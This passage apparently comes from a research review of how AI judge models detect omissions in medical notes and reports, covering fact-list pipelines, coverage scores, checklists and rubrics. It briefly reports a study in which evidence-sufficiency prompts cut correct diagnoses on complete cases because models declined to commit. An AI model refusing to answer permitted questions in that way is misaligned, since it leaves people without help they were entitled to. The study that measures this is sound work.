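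A judge that only imagines the rival gets neither piece of information. It would have to average the two outcomes by their likelihood, which gives 51% again. If the judge had been treating the passes as a fair sample, imagining the rival might remind it that failures could exist and lead it to the right calculation. But if it invents three failures and treats them as evidence, it will move towards 27% without justification. As with the two forecasts that Lou and Sun showed GPT-4, real opposing evidence can have an effect that an instruction cannot.

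The judge cannot tell from the three passes how many results the seller left out, so that question should go to someone with access to the records. The judge also needs to know how the seller chose which results to show, because seven missing results change nothing if the three shown were drawn at random.

| What the judge knows | Justified probability that the product is good |
|---|---|
| The seller picked the passes, number of tests unknown | Between 50% and 80%, depending on the assumed number |
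| Seven results are missing, rule unknown | Depends on the assumed rule |
| The seller ran ten tests and picked the passes | 51% |
| The same, and a rival picked three failures from the ten | 27% |

When the prompt can supply both the number and the rule, the judge can do the same calculation as the buyer. Jhang's follow-up gives some reason to expect this to help, because the models updated probabilities much more accurately when they worked through the arithmetic.

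None of these experiments gave a judge evidence selected by an interested party, so the argument for selection prompts relies on arithmetic and on results from other tasks. The closest result for judges is the earlier finding that warning them a record was incomplete led them to catch more faults but also to raise more false alarms.

### Suspicion without discrimination

The main objection to all these prompts is that the judge has to invent whatever is missing, and it can do that even when the note is complete.

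*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured this drawback in models that answer medical questions. The models were instructed to list the evidence present and missing and decide whether they had enough before answering, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if they didn't. Across 1,200 pairs of answers, the share of unsafely overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. But on complete cases with a known diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, mainly because the models declined to commit to a diagnosis.

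| Model | Overconfident answers, standard prompt → new prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −58 points |

The overall drop of 30 points overstates the typical drop. Averaging the four models equally gives 19 points, so Gemini must have contributed more than its share of the cases. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt helped more than it hurt.

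With the new prompt, the models asked for missing information in 63.8% of answers, up from 10.6%, but their ability to identify what was missing improved much less. They identified the evidence that Afrasyab had removed in 19.4% of answers, up from 8.3%. He removed detail only from certain kinds of cases, which made up about three fifths of the total, but even in those the models identified the right gap at most about a third of the time.

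Afrasyab also tested the headings without the instruction to hold back, using a subset of 480 answers per prompt. The headings alone reduced overconfidence from 46.7% to 37.7%, and adding the instruction reduced it to 22.9%. When the headings were combined with an order to commit to an answer, overconfidence rose to 79.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the models what to do about missing evidence, which is close to setting their threshold for answering.

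The size of the benefit is uncertain because the model that scored the answers flagged many that physicians considered safe. With a second scoring model, the overall reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The tested models were also answering questions, and a model acting as a judge might behave differently.

Considering the opposite partly protects against this problem because it also makes the judge question its negative verdicts. But it helps only if the judge reverses more wrong verdicts than right ones. One of Fox and colleagues' yes/no judges flagged 40.3% of notes with omissions and 31.8% of intact ones. If arguing the opposite led it to reverse one verdict in five, whether or not the verdict was right, it would flag 44.2% of the notes with omissions and 39.1% of the intact ones. Its detection rate would rise, but its AUC would fall from 0.54 to 0.53.

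### Controls for over-correction

A test of these prompts therefore needs honest, complete presentations whose scores should not drop. For omissions, these are intact notes. For selection, the control is a seller who ran three tests and shows all three, and the prompt has to state that the seller ran only three. Otherwise, a judge would not be wrong to lower its estimate for both honest and selective sellers.

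The election experiment suggests another control. Some judges would write a reason the note might be incomplete, some a reason it might be complete, and some no reason. If both kinds of reason equally improve judges' ability to tell the flawed note from the intact one in each pair, the benefit comes from the extra writing. If arguing for incompleteness lowers the scores of flawed and intact notes alike, the prompt has only shifted the judges' threshold.

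For selection prompts, the tester should subtract the drop for the honest seller from the drop for the selective one. Suppose a judge outputs 80% for both sellers under a plain prompt. With a selection prompt, it outputs 60% for the selective seller, who picked three passes from ten tests, and 62% for the honest seller, who showed everything. The selective seller lost 20 points, but the honest one lost 18 despite omitting nothing, so only two points reflect the selection.

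## Listing the source's facts and checking each one

When a judge has the source behind a text, such as the transcript of a consultation, it can list the facts in the source and check whether the text contains each one. This method, enumerate-then-check, replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed checks, each marking one named fact as present or absent. The judge then doesn't have to guess what might be missing, as it does when it argues against its first impression.

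The question "does the note record the penicillin allergy?" gives the model words to search for. It helps much the same way as Fu and colleagues' placeholders, but nobody has to know beforehand where the gaps are.

### Origins in scoring medical summaries

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this method to score summaries of a patient's history, which doctors use to list possible diagnoses. GPT-4 split the conversation between doctor and patient into separate facts and marked each one as present in the summary or omitted. Under its strict standard, a summary that changed "severe pain" to "pain" counted as omitting the fact.

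Each omitted fact then added a penalty of 1 if it was critical, 0.5 if it was important and 0.1 otherwise. One summary, for a woman with fatigue and dizziness, left out five facts and received a total penalty of 1.8. Omitting her low haemoglobin added 1, omitting her slightly reduced heart function added 0.5, and omitting three minor facts, including that she had eaten two cheeseburgers at McDonald's, added 0.1 each.

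A fact's importance depends on the case. A patient's love of iceberg lettuce is trivial until the doctor suspects listeria, an infection that spreads through food. Schumacher and colleagues therefore added a second weight, which is higher for facts that few others could replace. If n facts point to the same underlying process, each gets 1/n. Pain and swelling at one joint get ½ each as signs of inflammation, while a lone clue gets 1. The penalty is the larger of the two weights.

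Three physicians reviewed 330 of the model's facts. They agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted the fact and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. They saw most of the model's answers before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. Schumacher and colleagues used the penalties to rank the models that wrote the summaries, but did not test whether the totals distinguished a complete summary from the same summary with a fact removed.

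### Following one allergy through the procedure

Fox and colleagues turned the idea into a judge and ran that test. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out:

| Step | What the model sees | What it returns | The allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Transcript | Numbered facts, each with supporting evidence | On the list, with the patient's words |
| Audit | Transcript and list | A shorter list, with each fact graded for severity | Kept and graded critical |
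| Check | Note and list, without the grades | Present, partly present or absent, for each fact | Absent |
| Second look | Note and the absent facts | A quotation from the note for any fact the check missed | No quotation, so still absent |
| Decide | No model involved | A flag if any critical fact is absent | Flagged, with the allergy named |

The model that extracts the facts never sees the note, because if it did, it would tend to list what the note contains. To enforce this, the software samples three passages from every note of the consultation and stops the run if any of them appears in the extraction prompt.

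The audit removes facts that would cause needless flags. The model extracted 1,833 facts for 47 consultations, and the audit dropped 9 that the transcript did not support, 43 duplicates and 62 that nobody would expect a note to record. It also grades the remaining facts on the benchmark's severity rubric.

A single call checks the whole list and must return a verdict for each numbered fact. A fact counts as present even if it is reworded or appears under an unexpected heading. The checking model doesn't get the severity grades, in case they affect how thoroughly it searches. The second check overturned 79 of 299 absent verdicts but made no measurable difference to how well the judge separated notes.

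A cheaper two-stage version only extracts and checks. It answers present or absent and produces no severity grades.

### How well it separates flawed notes from intact ones

Fox and colleagues first tested both versions on pairs held out from prompt optimisation, which matched 131 notes with an omission to the intact notes from the same 47 consultations. The two-stage pipeline's paired discrimination on omissions averaged 0.786 over three runs (range 0.771 to 0.801). The best judge given a single question about the whole note ranged from 0.531 to 0.649 on the same pairs. The pipeline ordered more pairs correctly than this judge in 25 consultations and fewer in 7. The three-stage version, which includes the audit, averaged 0.762.

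When the three-stage pipeline judged single notes, with no twin for comparison, its rule was to flag any note that lacked a critical fact. On the full set of 293 notes with omissions and 112 intact notes, it detected 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact notes. It detected 39.7% of the omissions labeled critical in the benchmark.

The formula for yes/no judges turns those rates into an AUC of 0.61. That is only moderately better than the 0.54 of the simple yes/no judge asked once about support and completeness, because the rule misses three quarters of the omissions. Its advantage is that most of its flags are right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission and the benchmark's rates hold:

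| Judge | Flawed notes flagged | Intact notes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple yes/no judge | 81 of 200 | 254 of 800 | 24% |
| Rule on critical facts | 49 of 200 | 22 of 800 | 69% |

A clinic could act on the second row, but the first would send reviewers to hundreds of notes with nothing wrong.

The result also held when a Gemini model did the checking, using the same fact lists and grades. On the held-out pairs, the rule detected 22.1% of omissions, with one false alarm among the 47 intact notes. But Gemini was already a better judge without the procedure. It detected 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate when it scored the whole note, so the procedure added less than six percentage points.

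### Does the list help, or the separate verdicts?

The pipeline differs from a simple judge in two ways, since it has a list of facts and it gives a verdict on each one. To find out which matters, Fox and colleagues put the pipeline's audited list into the prompt of a simple judge and still asked for one score from 0 to 10. All of these results are for omissions in the held-out pairs, with the same judge model and no reasoning before the answer:

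| What the judge had and did | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| No list, one score | 0.570 |
| Fact list, one score | 0.634 |
| Fact list, a verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list raised the result by 0.064, about 30% of the total gain, and the separate verdicts added the remaining 0.152.

The split is approximate because the middle row comes from a single run and the top row is an average of three runs between 0.508 and 0.603. The list accounts for 45% of the gain when measured from the worst of those runs, but only 17% when measured from the best. The pipeline in the bottom row also used its own unaudited list, with 39 facts per note instead of 38. The separate verdicts still made the larger difference in every case.

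Even when given the list of facts, the single-score judge used only four different scores across all 198 held-out notes. When a judge given the exact facts to look for has to combine 38 findings into one number, that number can still fail to reflect a missing fact. Coarse marking scales also lose information when findings are converted into a score.

Rewriting the check's instructions did not help either. An automatic optimiser expanded them from 564 to 3,183 characters, adding sensible advice about doses, negations and uncertain diagnoses. Paired discrimination on the held-out pairs was 0.779 with the new instructions and 0.801 with the old.

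### Criteria, checklists and fact lists

Breaking a judgment into parts helps only when the parts are specific facts. On the full set, Fox and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the task. In one, the judge used an open question to score each of a handful of abstract qualities. In another, it wrote a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript and answered each item. They also wrote a deliberately naive method, modeled on the widely used open-source evaluation library RAGAS, that extracted about 62 facts per consultation and checked them all without an audit.

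| What the judge works through | Paired, omissions | Paired, added or altered content | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole note at once (best simple judge) | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Abstract criteria | 0.568 | 0.890 | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 0.647 | 0.744 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Naive list of about 62 facts | 0.817 | 0.665 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
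| Audited list of about 38 facts | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |

Model judges did worse when they scored a note on abstract criteria than when they gave the whole note a single score. Whether a note is complete is as hard to judge when completeness is one of five criteria as when it is the only question.

The short checklist probably did poorly because it left out many of the facts that Fox and colleagues had removed from the notes. If a list doesn't contain the removed fact, even a perfect checker will score the flawed note and its twin equally. If it contains that fact in a share c of pairs, the checker gets those right and ties the rest, so

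paired discrimination = c + (1 − c) / 2 = (1 + c) / 2

A score of 0.647 would then mean that the checklist had the right item in 29% of pairs, and a score of 0.817 would mean that the longer list had it in 63%. Real checkers make mistakes, so the lists may have had the right item more often than these figures suggest.

The length of a list stops mattering once it is reasonably complete. On the held-out pairs, the naive recipe scored 0.801 with 62 facts, no better than the two-stage pipeline's best run with 39 facts. The two methods also used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

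The naive recipe had the best paired discrimination of the five, yet it flagged 98.7% of intact notes. Its verdicts on individual facts were informative, but it lost that information when it combined them by flagging any note that did not fully cover the list.

### One missing fact in 38

The usual way to combine the verdicts is to calculate coverage, the share of listed facts that the note contains. With 38 facts, one omission lowers coverage by 1/38, or 2.6 percentage points. But intact notes in the held-out set averaged 95.3% rather than 100%, because good notes leave things out and checkers make mistakes. Notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

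Differences between notes easily swamp a gap of that size. Suppose one note lacks only the penicillin allergy, and another records everything important but leaves out two minor details:

- note without the allergy: 37 / 38 = 97.4%
- note without two minor details: 36 / 38 = 94.7%

Any cut-off that flags the dangerous note also flags the harmless one. The rule on critical facts classifies both notes correctly because it depends on which fact is missing rather than how many are.

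Fox and colleagues compared a cut-off on coverage with the rule on the same held-out verdicts. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the cut-off detected 7.6% of omissions and the rule detected 20.6%. The coverage score already weighted critical facts four times as heavily as peripheral ones, so weighting alone does not solve the problem.

Flagging a note for any absent fact fails in the opposite direction. If the checker independently marks 3.2% of an intact note's facts absent, the chance that at least one of 39 facts triggers a flag is

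1 − 0.968³⁹ ≈ 72%

That rule flagged 72.3% of the benchmark's intact notes. Checking a long list requires either an extremely accurate checker or a rule that ignores most of the items.

Extending the rule to facts graded "supporting" raised detection on the full set from 24.6% to 59.0%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7% to 35.7%. The AUC rose only from 0.61 to 0.62, so the change was almost entirely a threshold shift.

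Another way to limit the list is to rank it. *OmitEHR* (2026) checks summaries of hospital stays. For each sentence in the patient's records, it estimates the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in the summary. It keeps the K sentences with the highest probabilities and shows a reviewer those that the summary doesn't cover. With a larger K, the method finds more omissions, but the reviewer has more to read.

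Fox and colleagues devised the rule on critical facts after seeing the held-out verdicts, which can make a method look better than it is. Another way of scoring the verdicts detected 46.9% of omissions in an early trial but only 22.9% on the held-out pairs. The rule has held up better, detecting 27.8% of the 162 omissions in the full set that were not used to design it.

The severity grades are also generous. A physician co-author graded ten of the facts that triggered the rule, without seeing the pipeline's grades, and called only one critical, then raised that to six after reading the pipeline's reasons. All ten were at least worth recording, so a flag usually points to a real gap, but perhaps a less dangerous one than the label suggests. A stricter definition of "critical" would change both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

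### The circularity objection

Fox and colleagues built their benchmark by listing the facts in each transcript and deleting one from the note. The pipeline also lists the facts in each transcript, then looks for one missing from the note. It could therefore do well because it repeats the steps that created the omissions, rather than because it is good at finding omissions in general. The model that extracts facts for the pipeline also generated the benchmark's fact lists, and the pipeline's auditing model helped verify the benchmark's pairs.

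Fox and colleagues reply, among other things, that the naive recipe did equally well on the held-out pairs, though it shares no prompts with the pipeline and uses the judge model to extract its facts. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on shared prompts or a shared extraction model. It doesn't answer the deeper form of the objection, because the recipe also lists facts from the transcript, and a benchmark that defines an omission as a missing transcript fact will favour any method that lists those facts.

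They also note that their extraction method recovered nearly all the facts in lists that people had written, which supports the answer key. They cite DeLucia and colleagues, who independently found that simple judges performed close to chance. That result makes the simple judges' failure more credible but doesn't show whether the pipeline's success is real.

Their remaining reply is that the physician author reviewed ten notes on which the three-stage pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The team drew these from 35 such held-out notes, taking no more than one per consultation. The physician read each note and decided whether a particular fact was in it, without knowing what either judge had concluded or whether anyone had edited the note.

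In six of the ten cases, the pipeline identified the fact the team had removed, while the simple judge did not flag the note in any of its three runs. One of these notes left out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. In another case, the pipeline flagged a supposedly intact note for omitting the patient's age, 74. The physician agreed that the age was missing but considered the gap minor, so the flag still counts as a false alarm.

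The ten-out-of-ten result is limited evidence. Its 95% interval runs from 72% to 100%, and the physician had helped design the study and knew its claims. On two of the notes, the simple judge may have been responding to a different flaw that the question didn't mention, which leaves eight fair comparisons. The question was also whether a named fact is in the note, which is what the pipeline itself checks. The decisions therefore show that the pipeline reads individual facts accurately, but not that it is better at recognising which notes a clinician would call deficient.

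Notes from commercial scribes test the deeper objection better, because nobody planted their omissions. Model reviewers had searched those notes for many kinds of error, and a panel of two other model reviewers had tried to refute each finding. The rule flagged 45 of the 87 notes with an omission that the panel had upheld, and 39 of 174 notes in which the panel had upheld no errors. In 34 of the 45, the pipeline appears to have named the same omission, judging by the overlap in wording.

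Those rates, 51.7% and 22.4%, give an AUC of 0.65, slightly above the benchmark's 0.61. The rule's threshold did not carry over to real notes, but its ability to separate the two groups apparently did. This result is also imperfect, because many of the 87 notes had other errors, the 174 were not necessarily complete, and models from the same companies did most of the work on both sides. There is still no set of omissions that independent clinicians have found and labelled.

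### What it costs and what it overlooks

At August 2026 prices, the full pipeline cost $0.45 per note and the two-stage version $0.094, compared with less than half a cent for a single call to a simple judge. The audit accounted for 71% of the $0.45. The fact list depends only on the transcript, so notes on the same consultation can share it. With about four notes per consultation, the full pipeline's cost fell to $0.14 per note. Running the same procedure inside one long-reasoning call cost about a tenth as much as running the full pipeline on a single note.

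The method is poor at finding commission errors, where a note adds or alters content, and its coverage score did far worse on them than the best simple judge. An invented symptom does not remove any fact from the list, so coverage stays the same, or may rise if the invention resembles a listed fact. Among ten held-out pairs with an added falsehood, the three-stage pipeline preferred the flawed note more often than the intact one. The method therefore needs a second judge that checks the note's claims against the transcript.

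*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces the check with a measurement. It changes one fact in the source, for example from a penicillin allergy to a codeine allergy, and compares the probability a language model assigns to the same summary before and after. The change should make the summary less probable if it mentions penicillin, and should make little difference if it never mentions the allergy. But the drop in probability was substantially smaller when a summary expressed the fact in different words, which is a serious problem for clinical notes.

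### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

The pipeline does not detect an omission when the fact is removed from its proper place but still stated in full elsewhere. On the held-out pairs, the rule detected 33.9% of complete removals and 16.7% of omissions that left a fragment of the fact, but none of the 33 that left a full restatement. On the full set, it detected none of the 57 omissions that left a full restatement.

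This follows from the instructions, which count a fact as present wherever it appears. That rule is sensible because notes vary in layout, and a checker that required the right heading would raise many false alarms. One could also argue that the judge is right to pass a note that still contains the fact, since nothing has been omitted.

The location of the remaining mention matters. In 55 of the benchmark's 61 pairs of this kind, the second mention was under a different heading. Suppose the allergy list no longer includes penicillin, but the plan says the doctor chose another antibiotic because of a previous reaction. Someone who reads the whole note will find the allergy, but someone who checks only the allergy list before writing a prescription will miss it.

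Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, so that a fact in the wrong place counts as misplaced, but they have not tested this. Their results with Gemini suggest that the coverage score already contains some of the necessary information. With Gemini as the checker, the three-stage pipeline's coverage score reached a paired discrimination of 0.636 on these pairs, although the rule still flagged none.

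### Material missing from the source

Everything on the list comes from the source, so the method cannot find what the source lacks. If the penicillin allergy is in the patient's medical record but nobody mentions it during the consultation, it won't be in the transcript or on the list, and a note that omits it will pass every check. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues gave the commercial scribes only the consultation, not the patient record, and found that errors were concentrated in allergy and medication information, identity details and invented examinations. A judge with the same transcript could catch an allergy that the scribe dropped, but not one that was only in the record.

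The check misses selected evidence in the same way. The seller in the earlier example ran ten tests and reports three passes. If the judge's only source is the seller's own write-up, its list has three results and the report contains all three. The judge finds 100% coverage and doesn't notice the seven omitted results.

With the laboratory's log of all ten tests, the judge can find the results that the seller left out, but counting them is not enough. At the earlier pass rates of 80% and 50%, the log could support very different conclusions:

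| What the judge has as its source | Listed results that the report contains | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's write-up of three passes | 3 of 3 | 80% if the judge ignores selection |
| A log with 3 passes and 7 failures | 3 of 10 | 0.7% |
| A log with 8 passes and 2 failures | 3 of 10 | 87% |

Coverage is the same in the last two rows, although one product is almost certainly bad and the other is probably good. A judge that only lowers a report's score for omissions would score both the same. It should instead calculate the probability from all ten results in the log, because then it doesn't matter how the seller chose the three.

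This has not been tested in practice, since Fox and colleagues' omissions were deletions that served nobody's interest. It also depends on who keeps the log. If the seller can delete failed tests from the log before the judge sees it, comparing the report with the log cannot reveal the omission.

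## Checklists and rubrics without a source to check against

Most model judges see only a question and an answer. When a pregnant woman asks a chatbot about a headache, no transcript shows what the answer should contain. Someone has to decide what it should contain and write a list before the judge can check anything. The judge can catch an omission only if the missing item is on that list.

### Who writes the list

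Experts can write the checklist. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 professional tasks of 11 kinds, such as summarising a court case or drafting a clinical note, and experts wrote or validated the criteria for each kind. A case summary must identify the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy sought. Writing the criteria for case summaries alone took over ten hours of expert time, which few projects could spend on every new question.

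TICK (2024) has a model turn each instruction into two to eight yes/no questions. CheckEval (2024) breaks broad qualities such as fluency into yes/no questions.

The checklist's contents can also come from an expert's reference answer. In Ruan and colleagues' method, a model extracts what the reference contains for each criterion, then does the same for the answer under test, and a judge compares the two. This separates covering a topic from covering it correctly. The tested models produced something for over 67% of the required items, but the best had an F1 of only 26.8% because much of the content was wrong. However, if the reference omits something, the judge can miss the same omission in the answer.

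### Turning item verdicts into a score

CheckEval's score is the share of questions answered "yes". A more general formula gives each item a weight:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here v is 1 if the answer contains the item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's importance. With equal weights, the formula gives CheckEval's share.

Suppose the checklist for the headache question has ten items. One asks whether the answer tells the woman to seek urgent care if her vision blurs, which can be a sign of pre-eclampsia. Another asks whether it suggests drinking water. With equal weights, an answer that omits only the warning scores 9/10, the same as one that omits only the advice to drink water.

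Giving the warning a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of 1 separates them:

| What the answer lacks | Equal weights | Warning weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to drink water | 90% | 13/14 = 93% |
| The urgent warning | 90% | 9/14 = 64% |
| Five minor items | 50% | 9/14 = 64% |

The last two rows now tie, although only one of the answers is dangerous. With any weighted average, enough minor items can make up for a grave omission. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) therefore recommends safety caps, which limit the score whenever a critical item is missing. Fox and colleagues' rule of flagging any note that lacks a critical fact follows the same principle.

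Jiang and colleagues describe a test in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult cases. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those with the highest weight.

*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) learns the weights for combining checklist answers instead of taking them from experts. Learned weights still cannot account for an item missing from the checklist.

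### Agreement with human raters

Most tests of checklists and rubrics measure whether they bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's. Agreement with people is a poor measure of whether a judge notices omissions, because human raters overlook omissions too, and a judge can agree with them by missing the same things.

In an early test, detailed rubrics did little even to improve judges' agreement with human scores. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested judges on eight datasets in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.414 when the prompt asked about quality in general, 0.468 when it named the quality to judge, and 0.469 when it also defined that quality and each score. On a dataset of news summaries whose criteria include the amount of missing information, the average correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 under all three prompts.

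Checklists had larger effects in Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Anything*, who tested judges on text, images, video and audio. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted a checklist for each task, and people chose between one and six items from it. The judges then either scored single answers from 1 to 5 or chose the better of two, with ties allowed. These are the results for tasks with a written answer:

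| Judge | Correlation with human scores, no checklist → checklist | Agreement with human choices between two answers, no checklist → checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.456 → 0.745 | 60.5% → 70.6% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.415 → 0.646 | 58.1% → 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.461 → 0.623 | 61.2% → 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.423 → 0.554 | 58.1% → 53.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.429 → 0.551 | 57.5% → 56.2% |

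The checklist helped all five judges score single answers, but it made three of them slightly worse at choosing between two. When the answers were images, video or sound, GPT-4o's agreement on pairs fell from 52.6% to 30.3%. Pu and colleagues found that judges tended to declare a tie when two answers did equally well on the criteria, whereas people still preferred the one that was better overall. GPT-4o also made up content the answers did not contain.

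*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the reverse. GPT-4o wrote checklists using six methods, including TICK's, and eight judges were tested with them. On 885 pairs of answers, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. On 250 single answers, every judge did better without a checklist than with its worst kind, but not as well as with its best, and no kind was best for all the judges. With six methods tried on 250 answers, one may beat having no checklist by luck.

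The human ratings may explain much of the conflict. In Furuhashi and colleagues' pairs, people agreed on the winner over 90% of the time, and there were no human ties, which removes one way for a checklist to do harm. Their scores for single answers were noisy. Correlations between raters were only 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones, so even an excellent judge could not match the scores closely.

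Neither experiment shows whether the judges noticed more omissions.

### When a report leaves something out

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) did measure that in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems, each with two planted security problems, and had Claude models grade reports on them. Some reports were correct, while others missed a problem, invented one, put one in the wrong place or exaggerated one. The judges could see an inventory of each system, so they had an easier task than a judge with only a question and an answer.

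Even with the inventory, judges without a checklist mostly passed reports that missed a problem. Sonnet 5.5 passed all of them, Haiku 5.5 passed 83.3% and Opus 5.5 passed 75.0%. A simple rubric helped Sonnet, which scored reports from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability. It gave full marks to 56.2% of the correct reports and to none of those that missed a problem. Counting full marks as a pass, the formula for yes/no judges gives an AUC of 0.78.

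A researcher then wrote six checks for each system, and a report passed only if it satisfied all six. Sonnet passed 95.8% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one. These results overstate how well the checklist works, because the researcher knew which flaws to expect.

Opus wrote 12 checks for each system from the inventory alone. The checks caught every flawed report, but Sonnet passed only 4.2% of the correct ones when using them, for an AUC of 0.52. Many of the checks required things the task never asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. DeLucia and colleagues' judges had the same trouble with the medical checklists they wrote themselves. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus agreed to within a few points when they used the same checklist, so replacing the judge barely mattered.

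Asgari and colleagues also tested unforeseen omissions. They added one more real problem to each inventory after the checklists had been written, then checked whether a report that omitted it would fail.

They tried this with two starting checklists, the researcher's and one that Opus had drafted and then revised after seeing 36 reports, each labelled only "pass" or "fail". Based on the labels, Opus dropped its unnecessary demands and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. Opus then reviewed each checklist four times for gaps and ambiguities, without labels.

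| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Unforeseen omissions caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 97.2% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Researcher's, after Opus's review | 5.6% | 91.7% | 0.49 |
| Opus's, revised with labels | 83.3% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Opus's, revised with labels, after Opus's review | 80.6% | 8.3% | 0.44 |

Reviewing the researcher's checklist for gaps caught more omissions but left the AUC unchanged, so the review had only shifted the threshold. In the last row, the review removed the open question, which one of Opus's notes called vague, and the checklist lost nearly all its ability to catch unforeseen omissions. There were only 12 such omissions, but Sonnet and Haiku also weakened the open question when they reviewed the checklist.

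The pattern held for other deletions. Across all their revisions, the reviewing models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch a particular flawed report, and just two had ever helped to fail a correct one.

The open question worked well because the judge could search the inventory for an answer. Without a source, the question becomes "is anything missing?" again, which judges answer badly.

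Longer checklists can also do harm when they contain only general items. On 160 answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source, Sonnet without a checklist passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks that all had to pass, it passed only 41.2% of the faithful answers and caught 95.0% of the unfaithful ones, so the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.68. The flaws in these answers were errors of commission, but an unnecessary check would cause a judge to fail complete answers in the same way.

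### Why models write incomplete lists

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* offers an explanation. Its experiments compare how well a model recognises the members of a set with how well it lists them all. In one experiment, the model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either says whether each word fits the rule or lists all the words that do. A program can mark both tasks exactly, and neither needs outside knowledge.

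| Qwen2.5 model | Judging each word, F1 | Listing the set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Larger models were better at both judging items and listing them, but they remained much worse at listing. With numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", the largest model judged every number correctly but scored only 0.79 when asked to list them.

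Someone writing a checklist has a harder task, because nobody supplies the 15 candidates. A second experiment came closer to that task by asking for every English word that can express a given meaning. The largest model scored 0.79 at judging words and 0.19 at listing them. The 0.19 is too low because the dictionary used as the answer key lacks some valid synonyms, but the model also found only 58% of the words the dictionary does contain.

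The gap can be avoided. The smaller models scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program instead of listing the words. GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason first. But both methods require a rule that generates the whole set, and there is no such rule for what a good answer about headaches in pregnancy must contain.

Writing tests for a computer program is a closer comparison, since the writer has to work out the requirements from a description. Qwen models that were good at judging whether programs were correct wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Most of the failing tests expected the wrong output, and some required behaviour that wasn't in the description. Reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.8's tests considerably but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

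*Judging Is Not Enumerating* concludes that omission is the main error when models write such sets. Its best evidence comes from a production system with 43,227 scored items, where model-written answer keys omitted items ten times as often as they wrongly included them. However, those counts depend on a model's judgment of what was missing. In one of the word experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model listed between 5.5 and 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, so its errors cannot have been mostly omissions. Together with the needless demands in Asgari and colleagues' checklists, this suggests that models add unnecessary items as well as omitting important ones.

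Comparisons with human checklists also show that model-written ones omit items. Furuhashi and colleagues matched 158 model-written items against 116 human-written ones and found no counterpart for about two fifths of the human items. Many of those concerned the format of the answer, so the gaps were not necessarily serious. They may be worse in medicine, where *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the broad intent of expert rubrics but missed their detailed clinical criteria. Ruan and colleagues also report that models cannot yet match the quality of their experts' criteria.

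*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 hard pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written checklists than with model-written ones. The models handled explicit instructions well but missed implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The benchmark selects pairs that mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

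An incomplete checklist is most dangerous when it omits the same thing as the answer. If a model leaves out the warning about blurred vision both when it answers and when it writes the checklist, the answer gets full marks despite the omission. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows a case where a missing criterion let a factual error go unchecked. None of these experiments compared the items missing from a model's checklist with those missing from its answers, so it is unknown how often the two overlap.

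### Testing the list before using it

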